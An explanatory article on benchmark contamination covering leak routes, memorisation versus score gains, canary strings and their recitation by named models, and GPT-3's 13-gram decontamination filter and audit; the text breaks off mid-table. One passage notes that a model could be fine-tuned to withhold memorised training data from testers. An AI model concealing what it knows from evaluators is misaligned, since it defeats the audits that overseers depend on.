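# Benchmark contamination: what canary strings and n-gram overlap checks can and cannot show

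## What is benchmark contamination, and why does it make a score hard to read?

Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers, copied or rephrased, in an AI model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, called test items, with a rule for marking the responses. The items that count towards the score make up the test set, which should stay out of training. Some benchmarks also come with a training set of similar problems that developers may use freely. Developers compare models by the share of test items each one gets right. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons for abandoning a standard coding test.

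*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the items in a test, from generalized accuracy, the success rate across the wider universe of similar questions. Most readers of a score want to know generalized accuracy. The answers to the test questions are already known, so the score is useful as an estimate of how often the model would solve such problems when it first encounters them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of nine governments and the European Union, notes that systems trained on a benchmark's contents or formats may score higher than they would on unseen data.

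Suppose a benchmark includes the question "A bakery fills 17 trays with 24 rolls each and sells 139 rolls. How many rolls are left?" A model that can multiply and subtract will answer 269, and so will a model that has only memorized the question and its answer. If the question were changed to 19 trays, the first model would answer 317, which is correct, and the second would still answer 269. But the benchmark contains only the 17-tray version, so both models get the same score.

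Let c be the share of test items that leaked into training, p the model's success rate on unfamiliar items, and q its success rate on the leaked ones. If the leaked items are otherwise no easier or harder than the rest, the score is (1 − c)p + cq, which exceeds p by c(q − p). Suppose a fifth of the items leaked, and the model solves 60% of unfamiliar items and all of the leaked ones. It scores 68%. A reader who sees only that score cannot recover the 60%, because c, p and q are all unknown. A longer test would narrow the margin of error around 68% but leave the eight-point bias unchanged. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the situation to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key.

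### How test items reach the training data

Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Tokens are the units in which a model handles text, such as short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion of them (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, *Hubble*, 2025). Post-training then uses much smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. It commonly includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and a grader rewards the good attempts.

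Test items mostly enter pretraining data by accident. People post benchmarks on public websites and quote them in papers and forum threads, and web crawlers collect those pages. Post-training data is exposed differently, because much of it already resembles test material, such as maths problems with solutions and coding tasks with checks. Developers assemble it from many existing collections and the output of other models, any of which may contain benchmark questions, sometimes in altered form.

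NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two open models, describes how NVIDIA compared its post-training data with 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 matching samples, about 0.09% of the total. Those samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6% of all the questions in the 30 benchmarks, and affected 22 of the benchmarks. So even a tiny fraction of the training data can contain a sizeable share of the test questions. NVIDIA adds that inflated scores can lead developers to keep a worse version of a model, because they use the same benchmarks to choose between versions during training.

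A model with web access can also look up answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues count this as another type of contamination, but most definitions, including the one above, leave it out because it involves no training data.

### Present, memorised, exploited

People who allege or deny contamination often treat three questions as one: whether the text was in the training data, whether the model memorised it, and whether the score rose because of it. Answering yes to one does not settle the others, and each needs different evidence.

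Showing that a text was in the training data requires searching that data or having a reliable record of where it came from, and few people outside the developer can do either. Evidence of memorisation comes from the model itself. An experimenter can give the model the start of a passage and see whether it completes the passage word for word, or compare the probability it assigns to the passage with the probability it assigns to similar text it was not trained on. Wei and colleagues used both methods and caution that they give only a lower bound, since a model may have memorised more than a given prompt reveals. An effect on the score is harder to show and requires a comparison, ideally between two copies of the same model, one trained with the leaked items and one without.

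Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, showed that how much a model memorises leaked test data can differ widely from how much that data improves its score. They split a test set of short film-review sentences at random, mixed one half, with its labels, into the pretraining text of the early language model BERT, and held the other half back. They measured memorisation as the difference between the halves in how well the pretrained model filled in the labels, and what they call exploitation as the difference in performance on the actual task after fine-tuning. In one run, with 100 copies of the leaked items among 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation reached 15% while exploitation stayed under 1%. But when the leaked items came in the first third of pretraining, exploitation rose as high as 17% and exceeded the memorisation that the test could detect.

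BERT is much smaller than current models. Wei and colleagues used models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and inserted test items into the pretraining data a random number of times, from 0 to 256. With 100 billion tokens of training text, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The gain mostly did not carry over to other items from the same test. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model no longer showed signs of having memorized them.

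That last finding comes from models tested straight after pretraining. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) also measured the effect after post-training. They inserted five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school maths) and MBPP (short Python programs), into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token run, and trained matching models without them for comparison. The contaminated models gained an early lead but lost nearly all of it as pretraining continued. Both sets of models then went through identical post-training with no contamination in it, and the lead returned, to more than two percentage points in all but one case and to four in the largest. Kocyigit and Yildirim describe the leaked information as "merely submerged not erased". The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the error bars leave out variation between training runs,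 so the size of the rebound is less certain than its existence. Measuring the effect only at the end of pretraining would nevertheless have missed the advantage that appeared later.

Test items that enter post-training directly can raise scores much more. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three ways of fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 42.47% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean samples, and 61.18% after training on 1.2 million. With 10,000 clean samples plus three copies of all six benchmarks, it averaged 53.27%. Training on the benchmarks therefore produced more than half the improvement that came from using 80 times as many clean samples.

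*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) finds no agreed definition of contamination, and cites work that counts overlap as contamination only if it improves performance. Under that definition, nobody can call an item contaminated until someone has measured its effect on the score, which is rarely possible. If contamination is defined as an item's presence in the training data, a search can detect it.

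### Question, answer and paraphrase

A leak may contain only the question. Training on a page that poses the bakery problem without solving it makes the wording familiar to the model but does not give it the answer, 269. *DCR* (2025) calls this data-level contamination, and calls it label-level contamination when the answer leaks with the question.

In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared contamination with only the text of test items to contamination that also included the prompts and answers. They pretrained small GPT-2 models from scratch, three times for each condition. On SQuAD, a reading test that gives credit for words shared with the right answer, the clean models scored 9.07, those given the text scored 9.78, and those also given the prompts and answers scored 11.45. Scores on standard measures of news summaries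 followed the same order. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the clean models scored 48.3%, those given the text scored 54.9%, and those also given the answers scored 51.0%. Guessing would score about 50% on SST-2, so this exception is weak evidence against the pattern.

Researchers disagree about whether leaked test questions without their answers should count as contamination. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) lists transductive learning, roughly what a model gains from test inputs without their answers, among the effects that raise a score but leave the test valid. Such leaks are still worth tracking because text alone produced modest gains in the GPT-2 experiments.

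A rephrased copy keeps the content of an item but changes the words. For example, "Each tray holds two dozen rolls. After filling 17 trays, a baker sells 139 rolls. What remains?" restates the bakery problem, and the answer is still 269. Translations and changes of format also belong in this category. Angulo and colleagues' practical rule for where the category ends is whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. Privacy would have prevented exposure to a paraphrase, but not to the textbook page from which someone wrote the item, so they class the latter as a different problem.

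The evidence is mixed on how rephrased copies of benchmark items affect scores. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that fine-tuning on such copies at realistic rates can raise performance on other, held-out items of the same benchmark about as much as fine-tuning on exact copies does, or more. Wei and colleagues put paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into pretraining data, and their models still failed on the original questions. The results may differ because the two studies added the paraphrases at different training stages. Finding a paraphrase in the training data does not by itself prove that a score is too high.

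### Two tools and their errors

Developers guard against contamination mainly with two tools. A canary string is a unique, meaningless identifier that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from the training data. An n-gram overlap check searches the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. A text of L words contains L − n + 1 of them, so the 18 words of the bakery problem yield fourteen 5-grams but only six 13-grams. The choice of n matters because a check can make two kinds of error. A false positive is clean material that the check flags, and a false negative is contaminated material that it misses. Suppose a check treats any shared run of 13 words as a match. The 19-tray problem shares its last 14 words with the test item, so the check flags it, although it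 is a different problem with a different answer. The version with two dozen rolls shares no run longer than "sells 139 rolls", so the check misses it. Jiang and colleagues criticize the n-gram rules in developers' reports for both kinds of error.

The 19-tray case also shows that error rates depend on the definition of contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) describes domain-level contamination, in which the training data comes from the same distribution as the test but contains none of its items. The flag might be correct under that definition.

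Measuring either kind of error requires samples already known to be contaminated or clean. NVIDIA altered questions from two benchmarks by cropping, paraphrasing, translating and other means, producing more than 10,000 versions, and mixed them with a similar number of unrelated questions from the same fields. Its pipeline shortlists suspects by n-gram overlap and similarity of meaning, then has a language model judge each one. The model caught 87.5% of the altered copies from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged only one unrelated question. Such a low false-alarm rate is essential at this scale. NVIDIA's removal figures imply a pool of about 23 million samples, so wrongly flagging one clean sample in a thousand would have discarded about 23,000, more than the pipeline removed in total.

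Developers can run a decontamination filter before training to remove any text that matches a test item. They can also run an overlap audit, usually after training, which removes nothing but sorts the test items into a contaminated group and a clean subset. The estimated performance gain from contamination is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean subset. The same mistake has different consequences in a filter and an audit. In a filter, a false positive removes harmless training text, while a false negative leaves a test item in the data with no record that it is there.

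An audit's false negatives distort the comparison because the leaked items it misses stay in the clean subset. Suppose the model that scored 68% took a test of 1,000 items, of which 200 had leaked. A perfect audit removes those 200 and finds a score of 60% on the other 800, so the estimated gain from contamination is eight points. An audit that misses half of the leaked items leaves 100 of them in the clean subset, where the model now gets 580 out of 900 right, or 64.4%. The estimated gain falls to 3.6 points. If the audit misses every leaked item, the estimate is zero. Developers have cited similar scores on the two groups as evidence that contamination did not affect their models. Jiang and colleagues criticise this practice, and an audit that missed enough leaked items would also produce similar scores.

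## How does a canary string work, and what does it show when a model recites one?

A canary string lets a developer find a benchmark file in the training data without comparing the file's wording. If copies get past the decontamination filter, the trained model may reproduce the string, and anyone who can prompt the model can check for that. Researchers first used canaries to study privacy, and benchmark authors adopted them later.

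### The privacy test behind canaries

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) wanted to know whether a language model trained on private messages could reveal a card number that appeared in only a few of them. They planted artificial secrets, called canaries, in the training data. The tester completes a fixed phrase, such as "The random number is", with random digits, inserts the sentence into the data a chosen number of times and trains the model as usual. Nothing else in the data predicts those digits, so a model that gives them an unusually high probability must have learned them from the planted sentence.

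The probability of the planted sentence means little by itself, because ordinary phrases get high probabilities whether or not they were in the training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare the canary with all the other strings that they might have planted in its place. They sort these candidates from most to least probable and note the canary's position, which they call its rank. With N candidates and a canary of rank r,

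exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r.

Suppose the tester drew the canary from 2²⁰ candidates, or about a million. If the model ranks the canary first, log₂ r is zero and the exposure is 20 bits, the highest possible value. At rank 1,024, the exposure is 10 bits. Halfway down the list, it is 1 bit, which is typical of a string the model has never seen.

The formula comes from counting guesses. Someone who guesses at random needs about N/2 attempts to find the canary, while someone who works down the model's list needs r. The list therefore shortens the search by a factor of N/(2r). Exposure is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, plus one, which Carlini and colleagues add to simplify the formula. Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses needed with the list.

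In one experiment, researchers planted a nine-digit number in 5 megabytes of financial news, trained a small model on the result, and computed the probability of all one billion possible numbers. The planted number ranked first, with an exposure of about 30 bits, and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Yet the model would not have produced the number if someone had typed the opening words and taken the most likely digit at each step, because the most likely first digit was 0 and the canary began with 2. A ranking can therefore reveal memorisation that the model's ordinary output does not. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same formula eight years later, pairing a check of generated text with a comparison of likelihoods, which can detect a slight effect when the generated text shows none.

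How often a string must appear before a model memorises it depends heavily on the model and the data. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, one copy of a canary made it 1,000 times more likely than chance, and four copies were enough for complete memorisation. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on billions of word sequences. Canaries that made up about one in a billion of those sequences had no measurable effect. Even 10,000 copies raised exposure, a measure of memorisation, to only 10 bits, far too little to recover the canary. These models were small by current standards, so the exact counts do not carry over, but a rare string in a very large dataset can still have too little effect to detect.

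### The notice in a benchmark file

BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks published in 2022, introduced canary strings to benchmarks. Its task files carry a short notice asking people to keep benchmark data out of training, followed by a GUID (globally unique identifier). This is a code of 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f), long enough that two generated at random are extremely unlikely to match. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes two uses for the string. Developers can filter out documents that contain it, and a model that outputs it has probably trained on some of the associated test data.

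Suppose a benchmark file contains the bakery problem under a notice of this kind. The filter searches every document for each canary string on its list. When it finds the GUID in the bakery file, it drops the whole document, without needing a copy of the problem. It would also drop a web page that carried the notice along with the version about two dozen rolls, although a 13-word overlap check would miss that page. But it would keep a word-for-word copy of the original problem on a page without the notice.

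*Canary Contamination in GPT-4*, a blog post from October 2024, compares the BIG-bench string to EICAR and GTUBE, two harmless strings that every antivirus program and every spam filter, respectively, should catch. Anyone can test an antivirus program directly by giving it EICAR, but outsiders can't run a developer's training-data filter, so they have to prompt the finished model and infer what the filter did.

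Other benchmarks soon added their own canary strings, as did the Alignment Research Center, an AI alignment nonprofit. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post written after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, many of the newer strings contain the whole BIG-bench string with something added. A filter that searches for the BIG-bench string therefore also catches files with these newer strings, even if the developer has never heard of the benchmarks they belong to. Some bloggers who write about AI evaluation have added the BIG-bench string to their posts so that filters catch those too.

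Sharing one canary string across benchmarks makes filtering easier but later detection less precise. If fifty benchmarks and a few hundred blog posts all contain the BIG-bench string, a model that recites it could have learned it from any of them. If a benchmark adds its own text to the shared string, only the added part can identify that benchmark. To support both uses, an author has to include the shared string for filtering and a separate one for detection, then test for the separate one.

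### Why a correct string is not a lucky guess

A recited canary string can count as evidence partly because there are too many possible GUIDs for a model to plausibly guess the right one. *RFC 9562*, the IETF's 2024 standard for these identifiers, defines several versions. In version 4, the random kind, six of the 128 bits are fixed and the other 122 are random, which allows 2¹²² different codes, or about 5.3 × 10³⁶. A machine that made a billion guesses a second for a billion years would have roughly a 6-in-a-trillion chance of hitting a particular one. A model cannot improve those odds by reasoning, since neither English nor the contents of the benchmark give any clue to the digits.

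An invented canary string is usually easy to recognise. When one tester asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the BIG-bench string, it returned ten hexadecimal digits instead of 32, and the last six were "C0FFEE".

The arithmetic rules out chance, but a model can also copy the string from its prompt or look it up online. The same tester first tried Llama 3.1 405B on Meta's chat site, where it ran a web search before answering. The tester discarded that attempt and switched to a site that appeared to offer the model without search. A recitation test is informative only if the model has no tools and the string is nowhere in the conversation.

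### Models that have recited the BIG-bench string

Testers have reported correct recitations from at least six models by four developers.

| Model | Developer | Released | What testers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-base | OpenAI | March 2023 (GPT-4) | The string, and code from some BIG-bench tasks |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | The string |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | The string, on the second prompt |
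| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | The string, on the third prompt |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | The string |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | The string |

GPT-4-base is the version of GPT-4 without the post-training that turned it into a chat assistant. It continues whatever text it receives, which makes it well suited to tests of memory. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* relays the results of a test that asked it for the contents of 19 BIG-bench tasks, not just the canary string. GPT-4-base perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of them: the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (a set of visual puzzles), simple arithmetic, a set of measures of social bias, and a task called Convince Me. This is much better evidence about the benchmark than the string alone, because it concerns the task files themselves. The test found no such recall for the other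 15 tasks. The visual puzzles had also been available separately from BIG-bench since 2019, so the model may have learned some of that material from other sources.

The Llama test is the best documented of the six. The tester asked what a canary string was, then whether the model knew about the BIG-bench string. Llama replied that it was familiar with the concept but had no specific knowledge of that string. When the tester wrote that it might know the value and asked it to try, Llama gave the correct string. A tester who had accepted Llama's second answer would have recorded a failure to recite. This was a single conversation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had needed one fewer prompt.

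Capitalisation also affected GPT-4o mini's answers. It described a benchmark that does not exist when asked about "BIG-BENCH", but recognised the real one most of the time when the prompt used the usual spelling, "BIG-bench". The tester made only about six attempts, so the pattern is tentative, but capitalisation alone might decide whether a test of this kind succeeds.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists the recitations by Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 but not the prompts that produced them. The missing prompts matter less for a successful recitation than they would for a failed one, because the model could not have produced a correct GUID, however the tester phrased the request, unless it had encountered the string somewhere.

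### What a recitation shows

A model that produces the string without tools or hints has trained on text that contained it. That text may have been a BIG-bench file, a research paper, a forum thread about canaries, or a blog post whose author added the string to keep the post out of training data. Zhang and colleagues note that people may mention a canary without including the test it marks, so a recitation can be a false positive for contamination.

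A model that recites the BIG-bench canary string may have learned it from web pages that quote it rather than from the benchmark's files, and this explanation has become more plausible with time. When OpenAI trained GPT-4, few people had any reason to print the string outside the benchmark and its copies. By late 2025, people had been discussing online for more than a year which models could recite it, and some of those pages may have reprinted it. Reciting the string is therefore weaker evidence of training on BIG-bench files for Gemini 3 Pro than for GPT-4.

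The tester who questioned Llama objected to this alternative. A developer using canaries to exclude benchmark data would most simply drop every document that contains one, and would have little reason to separate the test files from the discussions. If the discussions got through, the test files probably did too. The objection is a good one if the developer has no other filter, but it fails if the developer removes test questions by matching their text, because that could remove the files and keep the discussions.

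A recitation therefore supports different conclusions depending on whether the developer filters on canary strings. Google does not, so Gemini 3 Pro trained on any documents that contained them and passed Google's other filters. Its recitation adds almost nothing to what Google had already disclosed. Anthropic lists canary filtering as one of three decontamination steps for Claude Opus 4.5, so that model's recitation shows that at least some text with the string got past the filter or entered the training data by another route. The forum post calls the case mysterious and offers no explanation. One ordinary possibility is that the filter searched for the exact string and missed a copy split by a line break or formatting code.

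Even when the test files were in the training data, reciting the canary string does not show that the model's score rose. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* draws that conclusion anyway, attributing language models' strong benchmark results to training on the test data. OpenAI's own check had found parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data, but OpenAI then left BIG-bench out of its reported GPT-4 results, so there was no published BIG-bench score to inflate. Reciting the BIG-bench string also does not show whether other benchmarks leaked, or how much.

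*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, also overstates the case by treating an unexpected canary as a strong indication that a model has memorised parts of its training data "rather than learning to generalize". A model can only produce the random string from memory, so reciting it does not show whether the model solves the test items by reasoning or recalls their answers. It could have memorised the notice at the top of the file and still work out every item for itself.

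### What a failure to recite shows

A model may have trained on a benchmark and still fail to recite its string. One reason is that the string may have been too rare in the data, as the Smart Compose results illustrate. BIG-bench's string is unusually easy to memorise because it appears in many task files, in later canaries and in discussions. The string of a new benchmark with one file and its own GUID might appear only a handful of times in trillions of tokens. When the model trains on the string also matters. Carlini and colleagues saw exposure jump each time the model trained on the canary and then fall as it trained on other text. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that items included only in the first quarter of pretraining left no detectable memory at the end.

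The model may also have memorised the string but withhold it. Llama's second answer came close to this. Zhang and colleagues warn that a developer could fine-tune a model not to reveal its training data, which would defeat any test that relies on prompting.

Removing every document that contains a canary removes the evidence the recitation test depends on, whether or not it removes most copies of the benchmark. If the developer keeps thousands of pages where people copied the questions without the canary, the model will train on the questions but won't be able to recite the canary.

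A model's failure to recite a canary string is stronger evidence against contamination if contaminated models usually recite it. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the benchmark was in the training data. If a model trained on the benchmark would recite the string one time in five, a failure to recite it lowers that probability to only 44%. If the model would recite it four times in five, the probability falls to 17%. Nobody has measured this rate for the large commercial models, so a tester cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

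Access to the model's probabilities would allow a more sensitive test. A tester could compare the probability of the real string with those of a million random strings in the same format, since ranking all 2¹²² GUIDs is impossible. If the real string ranked first, its exposure would very probably be above 18 bits, even if the model never wrote it out. Carlini and colleagues describe approximating exposure through this kind of sampling, or by fitting a curve to the sampled values and extrapolating. The reported tests of commercial models used only generated text, which can miss partial memorisation.

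### The dispute over Google's filter

The recitation by Gemini 3 Pro led to an argument about whether developers should filter on canaries at all. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company chooses not to, and uses other methods to remove benchmark data. The post argues that those methods are weaker and gives three examples of material that could slip through:

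- benchmarks that Google did not think to exclude
- transcripts of a model's reasoning on benchmark problems, in a blog post that carries a canary
- a discussion among ornithologists about the answer to a benchmark question on hummingbirds

A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's filter keeps out test data better than canary filtering does. It searches for the text of benchmark questions, so it should catch the hummingbird question and the reasoning transcripts whether or not they contain a canary. The commenter called the filter imperfect but "pretty good", and would have preferred to use both methods.

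The critics' example of reasoning transcripts is stronger than their example of an ornithology forum. Ornithologists discussing a question on their own forum would have no reason to add a canary, so a canary filter would miss the page too. Google's method might catch it if someone has quoted the question. By contrast, a long transcript may work through a problem without restating it. A content filter would then have little to match, but the canary at the top of the post would still mark the whole document.

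The first gap is the most serious, because a content filter can search only for questions that the developer already has. It cannot find a benchmark that came out last month, or one whose authors keep the questions private but accidentally expose a file. A canary filter removes such a benchmark without any preparation if it contains the BIG-bench string. However, a content filter can find the many copies of well-known tests that have lost their canary notice or never had one.

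Which filter removes more test material depends on how many documents of each kind are in the training data, and neither side gave figures. The argument for using both filters does not depend on those figures. Searching for a few fixed strings takes little compute compared with matching every document against every benchmark question, and the main loss is some harmless discussion of canaries. Google may have reasons to keep that discussion, but neither side mentioned any.

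### A detection rule with a threshold

In most recitation reports, the tester decides what counts as success. A perfect copy of a GUID clearly counts, but a copy with two wrong digits is harder to classify. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) set a rule for this in advance in *AgentFairBench*. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents treat people differently in hiring, lending and medical triage when only the name on a profile changes. It has a public set of profiles and a private set that the maintainers use to verify results. Its canary is a 28-character token.

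The detector scans the output that a participant submits with a score. It first ignores capitals, merges repeated spaces and looks for an exact match. It then slides a 28-character window along the text and counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn each window into the token. This count is the Levenshtein distance. For a window w and token t,

similarity = 1 − distance(w, t) / (length of the longer string).

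The detector flags a submission if any window reaches a similarity of 0.85. A match can therefore have at most four errors in 28 characters, which give a similarity of 0.857, because a fifth lowers it to 0.821.

To measure false positives, Morla and colleagues ran the detector on 528 model-generated texts from prompts that had never included the token. It flagged none of them, so the true false-positive rate for such text is probably below about 0.6%. The highest similarity was 0.308. They also calculated that the probability of the exact token appearing at any given position in random text is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴.

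That second figure makes the token look harder to guess than it is. The token consists of the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and six random hexadecimal digits, which allow about 17 million combinations, against 5.3 × 10³⁶ for a version-4 GUID. The detector also tolerates four wrong digits, so it would flag about one in twenty guesses by a model that had learned the naming pattern and invented the digits. The control texts could not reveal this problem, because none of them came from a model guessing the token. A fully random GUID would avoid it, because a model would still have to get at least 28 of the 32 digits right.

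Morla and colleagues use one token to distinguish two kinds of leak. They publish it in the benchmark's public repository and attach it to every profile in the private set. They leave it off the public profiles, which they use as clean text for the false-positive test. If a developer's crawler collected the repository, a model that recites the token may have learned it there, and they class that as ordinary contamination. If the developer never had access to the repository, a recitation would indicate that the private set had leaked.

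Telling the two cases apart therefore requires knowing what data the developer collected, which outsiders rarely know. The paper also prints the token in full, so a model could learn it there without training on the repository or the private profiles. A second, unpublished token that appeared only in the private set would separate the two cases more directly, and the maintainers could still test for it themselves.

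Morla and colleagues point out that a flag can also arise without any training on the benchmark, because a participant might have pasted the repository into the prompt. The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence that a model has not seen the benchmark than it would be in a direct recitation test. The benchmark's standard output is a decision, a score and, in some conditions, a yes-or-no field. It has no room for free text, so a model that had memorised the token would have almost no opportunity to write it. Morla and colleagues call the canary a tripwire and say it is not a contamination test.

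### Reliance on cooperation

A canary works only if benchmark authors include it, people who copy the benchmark keep it, and developers filter on it, all of which is voluntary. Zhang and colleagues found that some tasks lack a canary even within a benchmark that otherwise has them, that copies elsewhere on the web often omit it, and that anyone can strip it out. Many test sets also draw on older material, such as Wikipedia articles, that never had a canary.

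*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* adds that the method cannot stop a developer who wants to train on the test to raise a score. Such a developer can ignore the notice, delete it before training, or even search for the string to find test files. Canaries help careful developers avoid accidental contamination. Statistical marks in the wording of the questions are harder to remove, but they too work only if the benchmark's authors add them before release.

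That requirement excludes many existing tests. Braun (2026) observes in *Excess Separability* that canaries do nothing for benchmarks already in use, because a canary has to be planned before publication. SQuAD and SST-2, the reading and film-review tests in the GPT-2 experiments, came out before *The Secret Sharer*. MMLU and GSM8K, which developers have cited for years as evidence of general knowledge and mathematical ability, were public before the BIG-bench paper appeared. Their authors could add a string to the official files now, but the copies already on the web and in stored crawls would still lack it. To find those copies, a developer has to search for the words of the questions.

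## How did GPT-3's 13-gram check work, and what did it find?

OpenAI ran such a search for GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter language model, and many later checks follow the same design. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes a decontamination filter that OpenAI ran before training and an overlap audit that it ran afterwards. A bug in the filter made the audit more important than OpenAI had planned.

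OpenAI had done a simpler analysis for GPT-2, the previous model. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues reported that between 1% and 6% of the 8-grams in common text-prediction tests also occurred in GPT-2's training data. They concluded that this overlap improved reported results slightly but consistently. GPT-3's training data was about a hundred times larger and came mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so OpenAI expected more contamination.

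### The filter before training

The filter first lowercased the test items and training documents, removed punctuation and split the text into words at spaces. Without this step, a copy that differed from the original only by a comma or a capital letter would not match.

The filter then collected every run of 13 words from the test and development sets of all the benchmarks in the paper. (A development set is a separate batch of items that researchers use to tune their methods.) The first of the six runs in the bakery problem is "a bakery fills 17 trays with 24 rolls each and sells 139 rolls". The filter searched the training documents for all the collected runs and treated each match as a collision.

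The filter ignored any 13-gram that occurred in more than ten training documents, because OpenAI had inspected these and found mostly well-known phrases, legal boilerplate and similar text that a model ought to learn. But if eleven different pages quote a test question, its 13-grams also exceed this limit, and the filter leaves every copy in place. OpenAI had already removed near-duplicate documents, which lowers the count for mirrored pages but not for separate discussions of the same question.

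For the remaining collisions, the filter deleted the 13-gram and a window of 200 characters around it, which split the document into pieces. The window was probably meant to remove the rest of the item and its answer, which often comes straight after the question. Suppose a forum post has 300 characters of chat, then the bakery problem and its answer, then another 1,000 characters. If the window extends 200 characters in each direction, the filter removes the problem, the answer and some of the chat, leaving 100 characters before the cut and about 800 after it.

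The filter next discarded any piece shorter than 200 characters, so it would drop the first fragment of this post and keep the second. A model can learn little from such short pieces, which may also break off mid-sentence. If the cuts left a document in more than ten pieces, the filter dropped the whole document, because that many matches suggest a copy of the benchmark rather than a passing quotation.

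OpenAI originally removed a whole document after a single collision, but this rule discarded too many long documents, especially books. If a test passage from Wikipedia quoted one line of a novel, the rule would delete the entire novel.

NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, the manual for a tool in its data-preparation software, lists default settings that copy OpenAI's numbers: 13 words, ten matches, 200 characters and ten splits. NVIDIA had to decide details that OpenAI's description leaves open. The tool removes 200 characters on each side of a match, although "a 200 character window around it" could also mean 100 on each side. It also counts how often a phrase occurs, not how many documents contain it, so it does not remove a phrase that appears eleven times in one book. Two developers who both report using GPT-3's filter may therefore remove different text.

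### The bug and the withheld results

The filter failed on long documents such as books, so GPT-3 trained on benchmark text that OpenAI had meant to remove. Two collections of books alone supplied 16% of its training examples. OpenAI discovered the failure only through the audit, and Brown and colleagues write that the cost made it infeasible to retrain the model on corrected data. The original training took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or ten years on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

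OpenAI withheld its results on six benchmarks. Four of them measure how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia, and a fifth, the Children's Book Test, asks for a missing word in a story. GPT-3's training data contained almost all of these five, so OpenAI could not reliably extract a clean subset to score. Much of the sixth, the One Billion Word benchmark, was also in the training data. For text prediction, OpenAI relied instead on the Penn Tree Bank, a collection that predates the modern web.

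### The audit after training

The audit set the match length separately for each benchmark, because a 13-word match can never flag a nine-word question. Brown and colleagues took the 5th percentile of item length, the number of words that about 95% of the items reach or exceed, and kept the result between 8 and 13. Matches shorter than eight words produced too many coincidences, and a higher maximum would have made the search too slow. Artificial word puzzles were exempt from the minimum, and the audit used two-word matches for some of them.

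A single match anywhere in the training data was enough to flag an item, so a 300-word passage that shared one 13-word quotation with a web page was flagged just like a complete copy. OpenAI also searched all the data it had prepared, although GPT-3 was trained on only about 40% of the documents from Common Crawl. Some flags must therefore point to pages that were not used in training. Brown and colleagues accepted such false positives because they wanted to be confident that the remaining items were clean.

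"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" then compares GPT-3's score on the clean subset with its score on the whole benchmark. Later work turned this difference into the estimated performance gain. If the clean score was more than 1% or 2% lower, contamination might have inflated the result. A much higher clean score suggests that the audit flagged the harder items, since removing easy items would lower the score. The paper mistakenly says that such a score may mean the audit flagged the easier items.

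The audit flagged more than half of the items in about a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed. The table shows ten of Brown and colleagues' published results. The QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP scores measure word overlap with the right answer, and the translation score measures phrase overlap with a reference translation. The others are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Task | Match length (words) | Items flagged | Score, all items | Score, flagged items | Score, clean items |
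|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | Questions about a passage, in a dialogue | 13 | 99% | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 |
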